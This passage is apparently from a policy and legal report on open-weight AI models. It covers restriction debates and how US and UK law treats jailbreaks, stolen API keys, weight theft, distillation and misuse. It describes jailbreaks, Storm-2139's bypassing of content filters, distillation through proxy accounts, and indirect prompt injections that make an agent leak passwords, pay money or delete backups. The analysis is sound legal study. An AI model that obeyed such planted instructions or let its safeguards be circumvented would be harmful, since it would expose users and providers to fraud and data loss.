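In July 2024, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being. The agency had found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on the risks and be ready to act if they grew. This advice followed from the focus on added risk, since a government can't show what a ban would prevent without showing how much risk a release adds.

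NTIA gave its advice under an order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Özcan and colleagues found that by July 2025 no enforceable American framework specifically governed open-weight models. CAISI does some of the monitoring that NTIA wanted by testing GLM-5.2.

The government has moved faster against hosted models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* recounts that in June 2026 Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak in Claude Fable. The White House then imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule so hard to follow that it withdrew both models. The Stimson Center argues that officials can use such measures as political leverage over companies, so restrictions on access also need scrutiny.

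Some of the pressure to restrict open models may be commercial. Lawfare cites an Axios report in which one source close to the Trump administration claimed that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but the motive is easy to understand, because a free model that performs almost as well as a paid one takes customers away.

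In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News, the companies accepted in their letter that the models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. These companies have commercial interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells chips that people use to run open models, and it has since bought Hugging Face.

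The best concrete example of the companies' argument came that month, when Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate an intrusion into its own systems. The safeguards on Claude Opus and Claude Fable had blocked its attempts to take apart the attackers' code. A ban on open weights would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking in, but it could have slowed the investigation.

One incident doesn't establish that defenders generally gain more than attackers. A provider could also have solved the problem by giving verified investigators a version with fewer restrictions, though the investigators would have needed to arrange this before the emergency. An open model was available immediately, and the company could keep the evidence on its own machines.

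Anthropic did not sign the letter. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open-weight models make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that "the opposite" seemed at least as likely. His company sells closed models, so he has a stake in the answer too. The disagreement is hard to settle because researchers can publish a safeguard they develop on an open model, while someone who misuses the same model at home leaves no public record.

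*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions on open models could reduce oversight more than they reduce risk. People who lost access to open models from regulated developers might turn to informal copies or to providers in countries with weaker rules. Restrictions would hurt poorer countries most. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs, so for many governments a downloaded model is the only one they can run themselves.

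The evidence for this displacement comes mostly from other restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite export controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. Both cases show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows how many would do so if governments restricted model weights, or whether the remaining users would do more harm.

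The paper's alternative is to leave weights open and govern the hardware, using an international body like the nuclear inspectorate and chips that can prove what they are running. This could restore some of the oversight that developers lose on release, but it would take years because computers without such chips will remain in use. Inspecting what people run at home also raises problems for civil liberties.

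In early October 2026, Lambert, an AI researcher who has long defended open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He thought the existing rise in cyberattacks would have accelerated, but without a sudden leap. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos. Its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little sign of unusual harm.

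A series of serious software flaws followed, including one in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. Some people called this "Black October", and the Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were overstretched. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive change that the whole software industry would have to make quickly, and he gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe.

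Neither the quiet month nor the bad one measures how much risk open weights added. Attackers may take longer than a month to put a new model to use, and victims may discover an intrusion much later. A surge in disclosed flaws can also be good news, since defenders must find flaws before they can fix them. To estimate the added risk, investigators would need to know which model, if any, the attackers used and whether they could have done the same with a hosted model or older tools.

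## What the law treats as intrusion, theft or misuse

An investigator who identifies the model an attacker used still has to find a law the attacker broke. Few of the relevant laws mention language models. Computer crime law is mainly about how someone got access, trade secret law about what they took, and contract law about what they promised. Other laws, such as those against fraud, punish the harm itself. One act can violate several of these laws, but some acts that worry AI developers may not violate any.

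### Open and closed gates

The main American law against break-ins is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It covers seven categories of conduct and carries criminal and civil penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*. The most relevant category is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. The law can protect any computer connected to the internet.

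For years, courts disagreed about whether people violated the CFAA by using a valid login for a forbidden purpose. The leading case is now the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, took money to search for a licence plate in a police database, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The court ruled six to three that he had not violated the CFAA.

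The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a briefing for Congress, explains that the case depended on the meaning of the word "so". The CFAA defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to get information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" covered every rule about when and why someone may look at the information. The majority took it to mean only "by using a computer". A user who is allowed to open Folder Y therefore doesn't violate the Act by opening it for a bad reason, but may violate it by getting into Folder X, which is closed to them. The court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot access the information, whatever their motive.

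The three dissenting judges compared computers to land. Someone allowed to enter a field for one purpose trespasses by entering it for another, and the judges thought the same rule should apply to a database. Under their reading, a customer who used a paid AI account to write phishing emails might have committed a computer crime as well as fraud.

In a footnote, the majority left open whether a gate has to be a technical barrier, such as a password, or can also be a written rule. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who plays solitaire at work. Breaking a rule that computers are for business only would not violate the CFAA. Breaking a rule against ever opening the "games" folder conceivably could, even if the folder had no password. But the Service also notes that much of the opinion suggests the Act requires something closer to hacking.

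### Stolen keys and open servers

Using a stolen API key is the easiest case to classify as intrusion. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes a thief who uses a stolen password as the "paradigmatic" example of access without authorization, and an API key serves the same purpose as a password.

A server left open by mistake is a harder case, because it has no technical barrier, or gate, to keep people out. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court considered whether a company could use the CFAA to stop a competitor from collecting data from its public web pages. The court reasoned that a computer hosting public pages has no gates to raise or lower. The stranger who used somebody's unprotected Ollama server in June 2026 could make the same argument. The owner could reply that companies publish websites for the public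 to visit, but nobody had invited the public to use this server.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 depends more directly on consent. A person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function in order to get access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control it nor consent from someone who has that right. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the stranger lacked consent and knew it, not that they got past a password.

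British courts have also dealt with misuse by people who had some permission. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), the High Court held that two police officers who had used the police computer for private purposes had not committed this offence. Two years later, in a case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords took a stricter view and held that permission to view some customers' accounts did not cover other accounts of the same kind. Neither decision clearly settles whether a customer's permission to question a chatbot includes permission to trick it.

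### Whether a jailbreak is a computer crime

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a jailbreak can violate the CFAA even when it comes from a valid account. He calls the technique prompt injection, though the user is the adversary in the cases he discusses. In his view, a model's safeguards are code that separates permitted outputs from forbidden ones, so a user who deliberately gets around them has bypassed a restriction on access. He considers it irrelevant that the model composes the answer instead of retrieving a stored file, because the user obtains information either way.

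The Act also requires intent. A user might get a forbidden answer by asking an innocent question, but Kilovaty points out that the form of some prompts shows intent. In one example, a model refused to write a post encouraging drunk driving until researchers added a string of letters and symbols that was designed to defeat the refusal and that nobody would type by accident.

Kilovaty mainly compares jailbreaking to SQL injection, an older attack on databases that is illegal under the CFAA, and he thinks jailbreaking should be illegal too. The comparison works well when a customer talks a shop's chatbot into revealing other people's orders, but less well when a customer gets it to explain how to hotwire a car. The second customer was allowed to question the model and has seen nobody else's data. Under *Van Buren*, it is hard to say which off-limits part of the system they entered.

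Kilovaty also discusses an objection based on the legal scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump", under which only bypassing a real barrier should count as a crime. A trained refusal looks more like a speed bump, since the same question may succeed on a second attempt. A separate classifier that blocks the answer is closer to a real barrier. Kilovaty concedes that the distinction is hard to apply to AI, and suggests that the law might have to consider the user's intent and the kind of content instead.

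The penalties don't fit well either. Obtaining information worth more than $5,000 can turn the offence into a felony, but instructions for making a bomb may have no market price. Kilovaty suggests distinguishing dangerous from harmless information, which may be sensible policy but would require amending the Act. He cites no court that has treated a jailbreak from a valid account as access without authorization, and *Van Buren* gives defendants a good argument against that reading.

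This uncertainty also affects people who test models for weaknesses. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar examines how the Act applies to different types of prompt injection. It begins with a March 2024 working paper in which 23 AI experts called for legal and technical protection for researchers who evaluate AI systems in good faith. A tester has to attempt the same jailbreaks as an abuser, so a law that made every jailbreak a crime would need an exception for testing.

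It is much clearer that the CFAA doesn't apply to removing the refusals from a downloaded model, because the user is working on their own computer, with their own permission. Even Kilovaty's argument covers only people who access a computer they had no authority to use in that way.

### Seven claims against Storm-2139

Storm-2139, the network that used stolen keys to sell access to AI image services, clearly broke in and also bypassed safeguards. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims about its conduct.

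| Claim | Conduct that Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Using stolen keys to get into Microsoft's computers, causing losses of at least $5,000 |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), circumvention | Getting past the measures that control access to Microsoft's copyrighted software |
| DMCA, trafficking | Supplying tools and services designed mainly for that purpose |
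| Lanham Act, on trademarks | Making or spreading harmful images whose hidden data named Microsoft as their source |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) | Running a criminal enterprise through wire fraud and fraud with access credentials |
| Trespass to chattels, or interference with property | Burdening the computers of Microsoft and its customers |
| Tortious interference, or disrupting others' contracts | Using up funds in the accounts of paying customers |

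Microsoft bases its CFAA claim on the login requirement, arguing that its computers are not open to everyone on the internet because customers have to authenticate. It therefore didn't need to persuade the court that a content filter also restricts access.

The filters appear instead in the first DMCA claim. That law forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Microsoft says that its software, including the content filters, is such a work, and that the defendants bypassed the filters to reach parts of it they could not otherwise have accessed. This comes close to claiming that bypassing safeguards is unlawful in itself. A paying customer who did the same could argue that they already had permission to use the software. Someone who altered a downloaded model would have a stronger argument, since they already have the whole file.

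The DMCA claims also let Microsoft seek damages without proving what each image cost the company. It can seek between $200 and $2,500 for each violation, and it alleges at least 2,500 violations under each of the two claims. For 2,500 violations, that comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

Microsoft's claims against individual defendants separate breaking in from misuse. Three unnamed users who allegedly got into its systems, but did not appear to make anything that violated its terms, are defendants in the CFAA claim but not in the trademark or RICO claims. Another man allegedly built a version of the network's software for Google's service, using what appeared to be stolen Google credentials. Microsoft accuses him of trafficking and racketeering, but not of breaking into its own computers.

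The celebrities whose images the users faked are not plaintiffs. The case is about losses to Microsoft and its customers, so the celebrities would have to bring separate claims to be compensated.

Microsoft filed *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* on 19 December 2024 in the federal court in eastern Virginia, which classes it as a trademark case (Law360, 2024). Microsoft seized the network's website under a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. These orders prevent further harm while a case continues, but they don't settle whether getting past an AI filter violates the DMCA.

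Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases up to June 2026, reports the seizure but no final judgment. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer members of the network to prosecutors in the United States and elsewhere, but the list mentions no arrests or convictions in this case. It does report prison sentences in Egypt for members of a phishing operation that Microsoft disrupted a month before it sued Storm-2139.

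### Stolen weights as trade secrets

An outsider who breaks into a developer's servers and copies the weights violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but an employee who had permission to open the file might not violate it by copying them. Justice Samuel Alito raised this concern during the *Van Buren* hearing, asking about bank staff who abuse their access to sensitive information. The Congressional Research Service confirms that an employee who is allowed to use business records for billing doesn't violate the Act by taking them to sell to a competitor or a foreign government.

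Trade secret law fills much of this gap. In the United States, information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A closed model's weights should qualify easily. The law forbids taking a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a duty of confidence, so the employee's permission to open the file is no defence. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

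The requirement of reasonable steps gives developers a legal reason to improve their security, since a company that left its weights on an open server could lose trade secret protection. Better security may also bring an insider's copying under the CFAA. An employee who defeats the copying controls that RAND recommends at SL3 has arguably entered a part of the system that was closed to them, whereas one who copies a file they were free to open has only broken a rule.

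Trade secret law helps a developer less after a leak. The people who downloaded Meta's leaked LLaMA weights had not promised Meta to keep them secret, and Meta would have had to show that they knew, or had reason to know, how the weights had become public. Weights that a developer has deliberately published are no longer secret, so trade secret law does not protect them.

### Duties to protect weights and report theft

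Some newer laws put duties on the developer rather than the thief. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, which could affect society broadly. Their developers must provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and must report serious incidents. The Act does not specify which attackers an adequate defence should stop.

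A voluntary code of practice gives developers a more detailed way to show that they comply. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, examined its third draft, which referred to RAND's SL3 security standard and covered weight theft and insider threats. A company could meet that standard and still lose its weights to a leading state's intelligence agency. Companies that sign the final code, published in July 2025, agree to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

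California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company may not have to report a spy who copies its best model. The definition also excludes failed attempts, which Representative Khanna had asked the companies about. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

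### Distillation between contract and trade secret law

A company that trains its model on the answers of a rival's model has usually broken the rival's terms of service, so the obvious remedy is a claim for breach of contract. *Van Buren* appears to rule out using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against someone merely because they used permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A ban on training competing models on the answers restricts how customers use those answers, not whether they can open an account.

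Using a fake account to get around a rule that nobody in China may use a service is different, because that rule limits access itself. The footnote in *Van Buren* leaves open whether a written rule can count as a gate. The argument that access was unauthorized is stronger once a provider has banned someone. Before *Van Buren*, some courts had held that a company could end a person's permission with a letter telling them to stop, even without a technical barrier. Someone who receives such a letter, loses their account and then returns under a false name will find it difficult to claim that they still had permission.

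Trade secret law can support either the provider or the distiller. American law expressly allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, but lists misrepresentation among the improper means of getting a secret. A distiller who uses a false identity has arguably done both. The provider would also have to identify the secret. The secret can hardly be the model's answers, since any customer can see them, and the distiller never gets the original weights. The provider has a better argument against model extraction, because the size of a hidden layer may be a secret.

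If a distiller pays with stolen cards or lies to get something of value, prosecutors may also be able to use the federal wire fraud law, which covers schemes to take money or property by deception over the internet or other communications. A distiller who lied about their location but paid the full price would be harder to prosecute under this law, because the provider received the money it asked for.

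Axios reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, sent federal agency heads a White House memorandum, NSTM-4, dated 23 April 2026. He accused mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities and proprietary information from American models. The administration planned to share intelligence on these campaigns with American companies and help them develop defences.

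A memorandum to agencies cannot make distillation a crime. It can draw officials' attention to the practice and make investigations more likely, but an American company that wants to sue still needs a contract, a trade secret or some other existing right. Kratsios also predicted that providers would get better at detecting distillation, and that foreign companies would then be unable to rely on models built this way. If he is right, technical defences may be more effective than lawsuits against companies whose staff and assets are mostly in China.

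### Licences for open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually accepts a licence, and what these licences forbid varies widely. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires users to follow a policy that prohibits fraud and malicious software, among other things. If a user breaks these terms, Meta can end the licence and require them to delete the model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard text that doesn't limit what the model is used for, so using R1 to write phishing emails would not breach it.

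Even a strict licence is hard to enforce, because someone planning a fraud is unlikely to comply with a demand to delete the model. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because an algorithm sets them rather than a person. If it doesn't, the licence may work only as a contract, and someone who got the file from a friend and never accepted the terms might not be bound by them.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documents otherwise required for regulators and for companies building on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. The Act applies to models available in the EU wherever the developer is based, and De Gregorio considers uploading a model to Hugging Face enough to make it available there.

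The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate and reduce the risks and protect the models from attackers, even if they intend to publish the weights.

De Gregorio finds the phrase "free and open-source" ambiguous. Most open-weight models would not qualify if it required developers to release their training data, but some risky models might escape scrutiny if it covered any model with public weights. The Act's text is closer to the second reading, since it requires developers to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the full training data. The licence must still allow people to use, modify and distribute the model, so a model whose licence has many restrictions, like Meta's, may not qualify. De Gregorio's worry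 about the looser reading is most relevant to models just below the systemic-risk threshold, because the exemption doesn't apply to those above it.

De Gregorio also objects that regulators expect measures that don't work on downloaded copies, such as request limits and user monitoring, and this criticism is harder to answer. He thinks a broad duty of "reasonable care", like the one in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would therefore favour closed models. He instead proposes controls on particular dangerous capabilities, such as consistently writing working attacks on critical software flaws.

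### Punishing the harm

Laws against the resulting harm apply however the offender got the model. A phishing email that cheats someone out of money can be wire fraud whether the writer used a stolen API key, an altered open-weight model or no AI at all. Someone who uses AI-written malware to break into a company's network violates the CFAA, even if they had every right to run the model. Since 2025, the federal Take It Down Act has made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Prosecutors in these cases don't have to prove which model the offender used.

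How a fraudster gets access to a model affects how many laws apply besides the fraud law. One who uses a stolen key may also face a CFAA charge and a claim from the provider, whose logs can help identify them. One who uses an altered copy of a downloaded model may have broken only the fraud law, and investigators have to find them without a provider's records. In either case, legal action usually comes after a victim has lost money.

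The person who altered the model is harder to hold liable. Someone who removes the refusals from a model with an MIT licence and publishes the result has not broken into a computer, stolen a secret or breached a contract with the developer. If a stranger later uses the model for fraud, American prosecutors who charge the uploader as an accomplice generally have to prove that the uploader intended to help with the crime. An uploader who advertises the model to fraudsters is at much greater legal risk than one who describes it as a research tool.

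Indirect prompt injection can also be difficult to prosecute, because the attacker never logs in and the victim's assistant carries out the attack. The Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that such attacks fall into gaps in cybercrime law. Its examples include hidden instructions for an AI agent to leak passwords, make a $5,000 PayPal payment or delete important backups.

These three attacks would probably lead to different charges. The payment looks like wire fraud. Deleting the backups could fall under the part of the CFAA that covers sending a command to intentionally damage a computer. The charge for leaking the passwords is the least certain, because copying information doesn't count as damage under the Act. A prosecutor would have to argue that the attacker used the assistant to access the victim's computer without authorization, even though the assistant was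 authorized to use it.
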